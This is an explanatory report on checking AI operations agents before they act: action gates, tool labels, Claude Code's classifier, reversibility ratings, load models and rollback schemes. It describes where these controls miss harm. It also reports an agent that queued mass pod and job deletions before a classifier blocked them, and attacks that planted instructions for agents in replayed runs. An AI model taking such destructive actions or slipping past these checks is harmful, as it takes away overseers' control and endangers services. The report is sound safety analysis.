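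Much depends on whether an agent recognises that it doesn't understand a problem before it starts changing things. Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to settle on the first plausible fault and interpret later evidence as support for it. In one problem, a database had the wrong password. An agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still concluded that the program had run out of memory.

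In 12.5% to 46.6% of SREGym runs without added disturbances, the agent gave a wrong diagnosis and failed to repair the system. Tane would want the agent to call a person in those cases, but SREGym provided no tool for doing so, so the test can't show how often agents would have asked for help. Clark and colleagues tested only agents, so the results also can't show whether people would have done better.

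People also make incidents worse. In September 2025, Cloudflare's engineers installed a patch that disrupted their API a second time. But engineers can usually ask each other what they changed and why, and they can read the rules that conventional automation follows. In AWS's October 2025 outage, engineers worked out that automatic failover was removing healthy capacity and turned it off. Engineers might not be able to predict an AI agent's next repair even if they had a complete list of its previous ones.

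Permissions affect how likely Hochstein's scenario is. Under AWS's rules from August, a person would have had to approve each attempted repair, so someone would at least have known about the incident from the start. An Azure agent in Autonomous mode could make several attempts before anyone looked.

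## What a check on each action can and cannot detect

Action-level gating lets an agent's routine calls run and stops those that look dangerous. It is the usual compromise between requiring approval for every change, which loses much of the time the agent could save, and requiring none, which means the owner may first hear of a mistake from customers. How well gating works depends on what the gate examines.

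### What gates examine

The simplest checks separate reading from writing. AWS's *Guardrails and tracking usage* describes a program that gives agents three levels of access to Valkey, a data store that companies often use as a cache. Agents can always read. At the second level they can also change data, but the program blocks destructive commands such as FLUSHALL, which empties the whole store. The third level, administrative commands, is off by default, and if an owner turns it on, each call needs explicit confirmation. Such a check would stop a flush, but it would let an agent run 200 heavy queries at once, because each one only reads data.

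Other gates compare each call with a list of forbidden commands. For example, Microsoft's operations agent can't run commands that delete things, but it can restart an application.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called an MCP server offers tools to an agent. The server's developer can label each tool, and a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it interacts with anything outside a closed system. By default, an unlabelled tool counts as one that can write, be destructive and interact with the outside world. The labels are only hints, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* warns developers never to base decisions on labels from a server they don't trust.

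A label describes a tool, but the danger often depends on how the agent uses it. Upstash, a database company, offers an MCP server for Redis, another popular cache program. One of its two tools runs any Redis command, so a single label has to cover both reading one entry and emptying the cache. The official Redis MCP server has narrower tools. Stacklok's catalogue page *redis* lists 44 of them, including one that deletes entries but none that flushes everything.

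Kubernetes servers show a similar problem. Glama's *kubectl_scale* describes a tool that sets how many copies of a program run. Its developer labels it destructive, and the label is the same whether an agent raises the number from three to 30 or cuts it from 30 to three. The server also has a non-destructive mode, but the examples in Glama's *mcp-server-kubernetes* are all deletions. Another Kubernetes server in Glama's catalogue labels even creating a resource as destructive.

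### A model as the gate

In auto mode, which is now the default for most interactive sessions, Anthropic's Claude Code uses a second model, called the classifier, to check actions before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the owner's rules, which can allow particular commands, block them or require confirmation. It then approves reads and most edits to files in the project folder. The classifier checks nearly everything else.

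The classifier follows a long list of written rules. By default it blocks production releases and database migrations, changes to shared infrastructure or DNS records, and the removal of machines from a cluster. It also blocks commands on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named, and new Kubernetes programs that run on every machine.

A user can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. By the same logic, a user who asks Claude Code to restart the checkout service authorises the restart at any hour. The classifier is mainly meant to catch actions that exceed what the user wanted or affect more than the agent realises. A requested restart can pass both tests and still overload the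 other servers.

The classifier also has little information about load. Claude Code sends it the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups, but not the results of those calls. If the agent finds that utilisation is 95% and then proposes a restart, the classifier receives the restart command but not the utilisation figure. Anthropic leaves results out so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also reports tests in which adding the results and the agent's own messages made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions.

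### Rating actions by whether someone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five Reversibility Classes for agents' tool calls:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the owner |
| R2 | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
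| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and availability | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can take back or make up for the result | Never act alone |

An action qualifies for R1 only if someone has recorded the whole earlier state, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The researchers' software asks a person about calls in R2, R3 and R4. For R0 and R1, it leaves the agent's existing permissions in force. It treats unrecognised calls as R4.

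The researchers used AI to help rate 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, and put 62% of the tools in R0. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches. Of the 148 new ratings, only 75 matched the originals, and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions, such as who would carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might notice the change, so other teams could easily rate the same tool differently.

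Waghmare and Sufi also converted MCP's labels into their classes. The converted class differed from their own rating for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. No combination of labels corresponds to R2, the class for actions that someone can compensate for at a known cost. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the gate refers a call to a person. For 20 of those, the gate would let a call through if it used the labels but stop it if it used the researchers' rating.

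The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see where the gate would have asked. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The researchers could tie 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the gate would have asked about all 29. A simpler rule that asks before every write would have caught 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked 1,904 times, or about once in every five calls. The simpler rule would have asked nine times fewer.

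All 11 extra catches came from a rule that treats opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the gate caught the same number of attacks as the simpler rule. The recordings all came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The replay gives no evidence about overloads, and because nobody approved or refused anything, it can't show what would have happened after an approval prompt.

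### A graded score, and an older idea

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score between 0 and 1. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches a hand-written catalogue for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. It gives each step in that sequence a value and takes the lowest:

- a step that restores the earlier state exactly gets the catalogue author's confidence in it, up to 1
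- a step that only compensates gets confidence × (1 − loss)
- a change that nobody can reverse gets 0

Suppose the author is 95% confident in a compensating step that loses a tenth of the value. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is above POLAR's minimum of 0.80, so the call can run. If the step loses a fifth of the value, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the call.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on the shop tasks, where POLAR often refused returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted.

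Even the airline gains are weak evidence for the method. One version of POLAR recognised only exact inverses, and the airline catalogue contained none. That version therefore refused nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Refusing more calls may explain the whole improvement. The POLAR paper also notes that the score measures how recoverable an action is, not how safe it is.

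In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. Because the penalty depends on lost options, nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. Deleting the only copy of a database makes every state in which the data exists unreachable, but flushing a cache leaves almost all states reachable because the service can usually refill it. The penalty would reflect an overload only to the extent that it counted slow recovery as a loss.

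### Five actions at two levels of load

A hypothetical service has twelve servers, divided equally among three zones, that can handle 3,000 requests a second in total. A cache answers 90% of requests, and the database behind it can answer 300 a second. The table applies the published rules to five actions on this service. The ratings are an interpretation of those rules and do not come from the rules' developers.

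| Action | MCP label | Reversibility Class | Closest Claude Code block rule | Effect at 5% utilisation | Effect at 95% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the database | Destructive | R4, or R3 with a backup | Deleting a stateful resource | Service fails, data gone | Service fails, data gone |
| Flush the cache | Destructive | R2 or R3 | Changing shared infrastructure | Database runs at 50% while the cache refills | Database receives 9.5 times its capacity |
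| Restart one server | Destructive by default | R3 | Changing shared infrastructure | Other servers rise to 5.5% | Other servers rise to 104% |
| Start 200 backfill workers | Destructive by default | R2 | Production migration | Database rises to 18% | Database rises to 108% |
| Move one zone's traffic | Destructive by default | R1 or R3 | Changing shared infrastructure | Other zones rise to 7.5% | Other zones rise to 143% |

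In the backfill row, 200 workers add about 40 queries a second, assuming each one queries the database directly and then takes five seconds to choose its next step.

Some of the classes depend on what the person rating the tool has in mind. Moving traffic could be rated R1, because an agent can restore the old routing settings exactly, or R3, because the move affects availability. With an R1 rating, the agent could move traffic without anyone's approval even at 95% utilisation, while an R3 rating would require approval every time, even at 5%.

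Each action gets the same rating at both levels of load, but only the deletion has the same effect at both. The safe level of load also differs between actions. At 50% utilisation, the restart, the backfill and the traffic move would leave every component at 75% or less, but a flush would send the database five times the load it can handle. A flush is safe only below about 10% utilisation, so a single limit for all actions would be far too strict for restarts or far too loose for flushes.

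### Why the action alone is not enough

The harm an action does depends on the action, the state of the system and what else is running. A rule based only on the action produces the same result in every state. It must either always block the restart, even at 5% utilisation when it would do no harm, or always allow it, even at 95%. A longer list of commands or a more capable model can't solve this, because the information needed to tell the two cases apart is missing. A classifier can sometimes estimate the state from the conversation, for instance if the user mentions that a sale has just started, but users may not mention such things.

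Actions that are safe individually can also be dangerous together. If the twelve servers run at 88% of capacity, restarting one raises the load on the rest to 96%, and the service keeps up. If two agents each restart a server at the same time, the load on the remaining ten rises to about 106%. A check on each restart alone could correctly approve both. Similarly, clearing 2% of a cache's entries may be safe once a minute but not twice.

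A gate that records earlier actions can catch some combinations. Waghmare and Sufi's software records whether an agent has read data and then applies a stricter class to calls that could send data out. Claude Code's classifier receives earlier tool calls along with the new one, so it could in principle count restarts within a session. It also checks the task description when one agent delegates work to another. But a gate can't count the actions of another team's agent unless the two agents share a record. Models may also overlook interactions even when they have the relevant information. In SREGym, no agent identified both causes of a metastable failure.

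The third problem is that reversing an action may not end the harm. An agent can move traffic back to its original zone with one command, so a method like POLAR could give the move a perfect score. But if the move has already started a retry storm, the outage continues after the command restores the routing. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and recommend using their classes alongside a separate severity assessment.

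Undoing an action can also destroy newer work. In eight of the researchers' tests, someone edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. GitHub's engineers avoided the same problem in 2018 by not switching straight back to the old databases.

### Giving the gate live measurements

A gate can consider the current state of the system as well as the action. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs a status check on the project and shows the classifier whether there is any such work to lose. Owners can also write a small program that attaches a note to a tool call's result for the classifier to read, and that note could include the current utilisation. POLAR also checks some of its conditions against the current contents of the database.

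For restarts, a simple rule could keep the remaining servers below 90%:

utilisation × servers in use ÷ (servers in use − 1) ≤ 90%

With twelve servers in use, the gate would allow a restart at up to 82.5% utilisation. If three are already out, the limit for the other nine falls to 80%. This rule would correctly separate the two restarts in the table, and it would catch the two agents at 88% if each gate had an up-to-date count.

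The count may go out of date between the check and the action, as happened with the DNS programs at AWS in October 2025. Each action also needs its own rule. The rule for a flush would need the cache's hit rate and the database's capacity, while the rule for a traffic move would need the destination's tested limit. Someone has to write these rules and correct them as the system changes.

A restart can also end an overload, as it did at Twitter, so high utilisation is not always a reason to refuse one. A gate that blocked every restart above 82.5% utilisation would prevent such a repair. A utilisation limit alone cannot distinguish harmful restarts from useful ones. The gate also needs the cause of the load and a prediction of how the system will respond.

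### Triggers that a gate can recognise

The argument also leaves out the many outages that begin with a conspicuous change. Nearly half of the triggers that Huang and colleagues found were engineers' errors, such as faulty releases. A gate that stops every production release would pause many of these without measuring load. Claude Code's rule on programs that run on every machine would probably have applied to an agent installing the telemetry software that caused OpenAI's 2024 outage.

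Sometimes the command also shows how much the action will affect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units Kubernetes uses to run programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran.

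A pause prevents an outage only if it leads someone to find the problem. OpenAI's software and Slack's upgrade had both run without problems in earlier trials, so a reviewer would probably have approved them. A gate can't stop a load spike caused by users, because there is no command to block. Gates are therefore more useful against large, unusual changes than against routine actions taken at a bad moment.

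### What it costs to catch ten dangerous restarts

Suppose a company's agents restart servers 10,000 times a year, and ten of those restarts would cause an outage. A gate that checks only whether a command is a restart can't distinguish those ten from the rest. To catch all ten, it has to send every restart to a reviewer, which takes about 167 hours a year if each review takes a minute.

| Gate | Prompts | Dangerous restarts flagged | Prompts per dangerous restart |
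|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every restart | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Asks about a random half | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Asks above a utilisation limit | 509 | 9 | 57 |
| As accurate as an early version of auto mode | 48 | 8 | 6 |

The third row assumes that nine of the ten dangerous restarts and 500 of the 9,990 safe ones happen above the limit. The last row uses error rates from an early version of Anthropic's classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Those rates can't be carried over to restarts, because the classifier was built to detect a different kind of danger and had no load data. The row shows only how much a gate could save if it had the right information and made errors at the same rates.

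A flagged restart can also still go ahead if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If reviewers of the 10,000 restarts also refused only 5% of the dangerous ones, they would stop an average of 0.5 dangerous restarts.

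A person added little even as a second check. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved each action, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

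These results come from a company that sells the classifier, and the testers worked in an unfamiliar test environment. An engineer who runs a service every day may know that it is the busiest hour or that another team is already restarting servers. After its 2012 outage, GitHub concluded that anyone on its operations team would have refused the failovers. But in Anthropic's study, the danger was visible in the text of the commands, and most testers still approved them. A prompt to restart a server shows much less, so a reviewer who doesn't look up the load has no more information than the gate receives.

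People seem to examine plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections are probably about style or approach rather than danger. Still, a plan to restart twelve servers one minute apart shows a reviewer the pace and the total, which twelve separate prompts would not.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents in operations in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* and find much better evidence for agents that read and diagnose than for agents that make changes. They propose that each level of autonomy have its own permitted tools, independent checks and required evidence. For a restart, that evidence could include current utilisation, the number of servers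 already out and how long a restarted server takes to warm up. A reviewer could use those figures to calculate whether the remaining servers can carry the load, which the command alone does not show.

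## Predicting the effect of an action with models and simulations

In a simulated test, *OpenKedge* (2026) blocked an agent from cutting a cluster's capacity at peak traffic because it could read the live load. But the current load doesn't always show how a system will respond. When one of several evenly loaded servers restarts, dividing the total load by the number of remaining servers is enough to predict the load on each. That calculation misses the extra load created when clients retry or a cache has to refill. Engineers can model these effects, but so far they have done so mainly to choose a system's settings, not to check a command in the seconds before it runs.

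### A retry storm as a series of random jumps

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* models a service and its clients as a continuous-time Markov chain, which jumps between states at random times. Each state consists of the number of requests at the server and the number that have timed out and will be sent again. The model jumps to a neighbouring state when a new request arrives, a request completes, a client retries or a client gives up. The odds of each jump depend only on the current state.

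In the main example, the server can complete an average of 10 requests a second and receives an average of 9.5 new ones. Clients time out after nine seconds and retry up to three times, and the queue holds 100 requests. If 50 requests are waiting and no retries are due, the next change to the queue is an arrival with probability 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10), or 49%, so the queue tends to shrink slowly. But the server completes only about 90 requests in nine seconds, so a request that joins behind 90 others has a roughly even chance of timing out. If it does, its retry adds to the load.

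The researchers add up the possible jumps from each state and draw an arrow in the average direction. With a short queue, the arrows point towards an empty one. With more than about 65 requests waiting and enough retries due, they point towards a full one. A computer can draw this picture in milliseconds. In a simulation of the same service, the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue had still not emptied 600 seconds later.

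The chain also gives the mean recovery time, through one equation for each state:

mean recovery time = mean wait until the next jump + average recovery time of the states it can lead to

The average is weighted by the probability of each jump, and states that count as recovered have a recovery time of zero. Solving the equations together gives the recovery time from a full queue, which rises steeply once the queue limit passes about 75.

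The researchers changed one setting at a time to find which values allow a metastable failure. In this example, it can happen when the load is between 9 and 10.5 requests a second, or when the timeout is between 5 and 10 seconds. The service recovers by itself if the load is lower or the timeout is longer, and drifts into overload without any trigger if the load is higher or the timeout is shorter.

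The chain can also show how far operators need to cut traffic. It predicts a quick recovery at 8 requests a second, and the simulated system did recover quickly. The formula from Huang and colleagues gives a much lower stable threshold of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 requests a second, because it assumes that clients attempt every request four times. The chain accounts for the queue limit. A full queue of 100 takes ten seconds to clear, only a second longer than clients wait, so a modest cut is enough for requests to succeed again.

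The researchers checked these results against a more detailed simulator, which they treat as the ground truth, not against running systems. The original chain did not match the simulator well, so they used 200 simulator runs to adjust it. This changed its timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54, and the two then agreed closely. The paper also says the tools have helped find and reproduce such failures in a cloud company's services within hours instead of weeks, but it gives no data on those cases.

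The picture can mislead when one server depends on another. In an example with two servers, the arrows at first seemed to show a stable system. Further calculation showed that the model would take ten million seconds, or almost four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour, so it could stay overloaded for a very long time. The method covers only retry storms in services that answer requests from a queue. It does not model cache refills or failovers that move traffic. The proofs in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* cover more kinds of feedback, but they establish only whether a modelled design recovers, not how long recovery takes.

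### From a quick model to a test of the real service

The same researchers, several of whom work at AWS, use the chain to decide which slower tests are worth running. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, describe the full sequence:

| Stage | Time needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the chain | Milliseconds | Everything but the likeliest direction of change |
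| Calculations with the chain | Seconds to minutes | Individual timers and retry counts |
| Simulation | Minutes | Real machines and networks |
| Emulation | Hours | The service's own code |
| Stress test of the real service | Hours or more | Any conditions the engineers do not test |

The emulator runs on the same cloud infrastructure as the real service and uses real communication software, but it waits for a realistic time instead of doing the work. The first three stages also replace the work with a delay.

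The paper's example is a server that can complete 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. The picture shows a turning point when about 40 requests are waiting and at least 30 more are due for a retry. The researchers then simulated a surge of 15 requests a second for ten minutes, followed by half an hour at the normal load. The service recovered with a queue limit of 35 but not with a limit of 150.

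A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the requests at the back time out before the server reaches them. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, which is within the timeout, so the server answers every accepted request in time. However, the shorter queue refuses requests during brief bursts that a longer one could absorb. Checking utilisation alone would not reveal the difference between the two versions, since both normally run at 50%.

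The emulator reproduced the failure with the longer queue, but after the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation. The researchers did not yet know why, and they report no stress test of a real service for this example. They say that the engineers who run services find stress tests by far the most credible stage, and that the other results have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

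The earlier stages make those tests practical, because engineers can try thousands of settings with the chain, check a few dozen by simulation and test even fewer on the emulator. Isaacs and colleagues had started to use the method on AWS's control-plane services and to recommend safer settings. They had simulated at most three dependent services together, whereas AWS's October 2025 outage spread through many more.

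### Looking for unsafe actions in control loops

These models can test a danger only after someone has thought of it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a paper-and-pencil method for finding dangers to test. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the system as a set of control loops, lists the control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could happen (Thomas, 2019). STPA builds on the work of Massachusetts Institute of Technology safety researcher Nancy Leveson, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it.

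In a control loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about its state. Klein (2025) gives the example of an engineer, the controller, who can roll a service back to its previous version and learns about its state from error counts and customer complaints. If an agent manages the cache of a web shop, the agent is the controller, and the cache and its database are the process. The feedback could include the hit rate, the load on the database and reports of wrong prices.

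An action can be unsafe in only four ways, according to Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*. For a cache flush, they might look like this:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | The agent leaves withdrawn permissions in the cache, so a former employee can still log in |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | The agent empties the whole cache when users send more requests than the database can handle |
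| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent flushes old prices before anyone has corrected them in the database, so the cache refills with the same prices |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent clears the cache in steps but stops halfway, or keeps clearing entries faster than the cache can refill |

A gate that blocks every flush would prevent only some of these. It would also make the first one more likely.

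The analyst then asks how each unsafe action could come about. The agent may reason badly, or it may have the wrong information, such as an average load measured during a quiet hour. The command may never reach the cache, or the cache may respond unexpectedly. If the cache carries out a flush but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that reads the timeout as a failure may send the command again. The second flush then removes everything the cache has reloaded since the first.

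The designers therefore need to give the agent a recent measurement of the load and a way to check whether the last flush took place. STPA doesn't calculate how much load the database can take or how likely each scenario is, so the designers still need a model or a test for that.

### Google's quota outage

Falzone and Treynor Sloss, who work at Google, use a 2021 outage as their example. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. A program called the rightsizer automatically reduces a service's quota when the service consistently uses less than its share. The reduction is unsafe if it leaves the service with less than it needs.

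Engineers had paid close attention to how the rightsizer calculated new quotas, but less to the usage figures it received, which came from several data collectors and complicated arithmetic. In 2021 the figure for a critical service was far too low, so the rightsizer, working as designed, set a quota well below what the service was using. Google's system held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but it did not notify anyone. The reduction caused a major outage when it took effect.

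Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what seems to be the same case and gives the delay as 30 days. A gate that compared the new quota with current usage could have stopped the change, but only if it got its usage figure from a different source. With the same faulty figure, it would have allowed the reduction.

Google says its STPA analyses have found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to outages, and that each analysis takes some weeks of engineering time. It has not published how many of these scenarios would have happened, or how many its usual reviews would have found. The 2021 case is also limited as evidence, because it is unclear from the article whether anyone had analysed the rightsizer before it failed.

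The method also takes practice. A typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, and choosing what to leave out is hard to learn in a short course. Holthaus reports that most people who attended a three-day workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems. An agent could help draft a list of unsafe actions, but someone who knows the system would have to check that the diagram includes the right feedback.

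### Trying an action in a copy of the system

A digital twin is a model of a particular running system that receives updates from it. An agent can try an action on the twin first and see the predicted result. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes this for agents that respond to cyberattacks. Before an agent cuts an infected computer off from the network, the proposed system tries the action in a "Response Sandbox", a simplified copy of the network, to look for cascading failures. These could occur if, for instance, the computer is the network's only working DNS server. The result goes into the incident record.

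The sandbox copies the network's topology (which machines connect to which), but the paper does not describe it as modelling load. A map of connections can show that two servers remain after a third has gone, but not whether they can handle its work as well as their own. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how well their system detects attacks and how quickly it recommends a response. They report no test of the sandbox, and their breakdown of the response time does not include the sandbox.

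Other designs do model load. *Adversarial Network Imagination* (2026) describes a twin of a telephone network that calculates congestion and knock-on failures, then tries out repairs such as rerouting traffic. Wang and Buyya (2026) built *Darpan*, a twin for computing tasks spread across small devices and cloud servers. It takes a snapshot of the running system and tries each possible action in a separate copy, so that every option starts from the same conditions. Because the real system keeps changing in the meantime, Darpan checks the chosen action against the current state before carrying it out, and needs about two milliseconds to reject one that is no longer possible.

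In one test, Wang and Buyya made a machine fail three seconds into a job. A fixed rule that moved the work to a particular backup machine finished the job in an average of 18.3 seconds over ten runs. Darpan compared the available machines first and averaged 12.2 seconds, also over ten runs. The test shows that a twin can improve the choice of where to move work. It did not include users who retry or a cache that has to refill, so it is not evidence that the twin could predict a metastable failure.

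A simulation may also take too long or find no safe option. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design for industrial plants that sets a time limit. If the agents have not found a safe plan by then, the plant's ordinary safety system takes over. A cloud service may have no such system, so its designers would have to decide whether the agent should call a person or leave things as they are.

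### What a dry run checks

Many tools offer a dry run, which processes a command without carrying it out. If an agent wants to cut a program from 30 copies to three in Kubernetes, a dry run can check that the program exists, the command has the right form and the agent has permission, then show what the new setting would be. For AWS's rented servers, the dry-run option checks only permission.

A dry run of removing a copy of a service can catch a misspelt name or a missing permission. But it doesn't send users' requests to the remaining copies, so it gives the same result whether they are at 5% or 95% utilisation. The telemetry software that brought down OpenAI's services in 2024 would probably have passed a dry run, because installing it was a valid operation.

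### Where predictions go wrong

The most basic problem is a dependency missing from the model. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for code changes. It scored predictions of which other programs a change would break on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the share of predicted failures that happened and the share of real failures that were predicted. Following the recorded dependencies scored 0.431 on artificial test systems, while a language model trained on the results of earlier changes scored 0.571.

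The recorded dependencies worked better than the trained model for the connections they included, but the model found some that were missing. On real software libraries, however, the model scored only 0.198 for failures caused by missing connections, even with extra information about how each program used the changed code. The study did not cover overloads, which can also spread between programs that only share a machine or network. A model of OpenAI's clusters that left out the link between DNS and the control plane would have predicted little harm to users.

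Models also go out of date. Wang and Buyya slowed down processors and network links without entering the changes in their digital twin. In the period after each change, the predictions of a version that kept its original settings were off by an average of 79.1%. A version that was updated with new measurements was off by 20.3%, and needed about six or seven measurements to become accurate again. An agent that acts straight after a change would be relying on the model when its predictions are least accurate.

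In *Agar*, Deshpande, Yadwadkar and Arun (2026) moved an application made of many small programs from AWS to machines whose storage was about a tenth as fast. Adding copies of programs had worked on AWS, but on the slower machines, new copies of some programs started so slowly that they failed their startup checks and received no traffic. The existing copies were left with most of the load. Agar predicts a range instead of a single value, so a measurement outside the range shows that the model needs updating, but an agent may already have acted on the prediction by then.

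Rare states are even harder to predict, because there may be no measurements of them. Agar learns which levels of utilisation have led to slow responses and treats everything below them as safe, including combinations that never appeared in its data. Data from a service that has never lost its cache can't be used to predict how its database behaves without one. Engineers can create that state in a stress test if they think of it beforehand.

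Prediction also takes time and computing. Su and colleagues consider it impractical to run every affected program's tests after each of an agent's actions, and *Toward Composable Network Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about simulating many possible network settings. For the 10,000 restarts a year in the earlier example, simulating each one for five minutes would take 833 hours of computing, which would be manageable for a large company. But every restart would have to wait five minutes, and a cascade can spread within two minutes. Emulating each restart for four hours would keep almost five emulators busy all year.

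Running the simulations in advance would take less computation. Engineers could find the highest load at which a restart is safe, for several cache hit rates and numbers of working servers, and store the results in a table. The gate would then just look up the current conditions. Someone would have to recalculate the table whenever a system change could affect the results, and the gate should not use it for conditions outside the tested range.

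### What engineers can calculate now

Some useful questions don't require a model of the whole system. One is how much capacity a service needs while an action is under way. In simplified form, Agar calculates this as:

copies needed = work from users' requests ÷ (safe utilisation − background use − observed variation)

Suppose users' requests would keep 4.8 copies of a program fully busy. Each copy also uses 5% of its processor whatever the load, and measurements of processor utilisation vary by up to five percentage points. If responses have been fast enough whenever utilisation was below 70%, the program needs 4.8 ÷ (0.70 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 8 copies. With ten running, an agent can restart two at a time. If a backfill adds enough work to keep another 0.9 of a copy busy, the program needs 9.5 copies, so the agent should not restart any until the backfill has finished.

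Agar can also help show which program needs the capacity. In one test, a program that received users' requests kept its processors busy while it waited for a slower program behind it. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler responded to the high processor use by increasing the first program to about 18 copies. It added only one copy of the slow program, and the slowest 5% of responses took about six seconds or more. Agar added copies of the slow program instead, which brought that figure below half a second. Across three test applications, Agar met its response-time targets with up to 36.8% less processor capacity than other autoscalers.

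Agar's formula has no term for retries, so it can't show whether an overload would continue after the action ends. For a simple queue, engineers can check that separately:

time to clear a full queue = queue limit ÷ capacity

Suppose two servers share the load in Amazon's example, and an agent restarts one of them. For a minute, capacity falls from 10 requests a second to 5. With a queue limit of 35, a full queue takes seven seconds to clear, so some requests will exceed the five-second timeout. Once the restarted server is back at full speed, a full queue clears in 3.5 seconds, and the service should recover. With a limit of 150, a full queue takes 15 seconds to clear even at full capacity, so if the queue fills during the restart, retries could keep the service down afterwards.

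## Limits, staged changes and undo: safeguards during and after an action

A system owner who can't predict what a restart or a cache flush will do can still limit the damage. They can let the agent act, check whether the service got worse, and reverse the change if it did. They can also build limits into the system so that no agent can change much of it at once. However, a check made too early can miss the harm, and a limit can slow down an urgent repair.

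### Stratus and its no-regression rule

Stratus, the research agent that SREGym later tested, undoes any repair that leaves the system in a worse state. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call this rule Transactional No-Regression. It relies on a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A service agreement is a promise to users, for example about how many requests may fail. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down.

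Stratus uses separate agents to detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. The first two can only read. The repair agent works in transactions, which are series of at most 20 commands that Stratus keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. Stratus records the state of the system and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs its commands.
3. Stratus measures severity again.
4. If severity is no higher than before, Stratus commits the transaction, which means it keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them.

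Severity may rise in the middle of a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves programs off a machine, and severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, so Stratus commits. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program, and severity climbs from 15 to 30, so Stratus restores the earlier version.

Stratus saves the old settings of each Kubernetes object before changing it, so it can restore them in reverse order. It rejects commands it can't undo, or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

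Chen and colleagues prove that severity, measured between transactions, never exceeds its level at the start of the incident. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that no transaction exceeds the limit on commands. Stratus enforces the first assumption with a lock, but the lock covers only Stratus's own agents, so an engineer, an autoscaler or another team's agent could still change the same system.

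The tests used two collections of simulated cloud failures. The best results came from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, so current models might do much better:

| Agent, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
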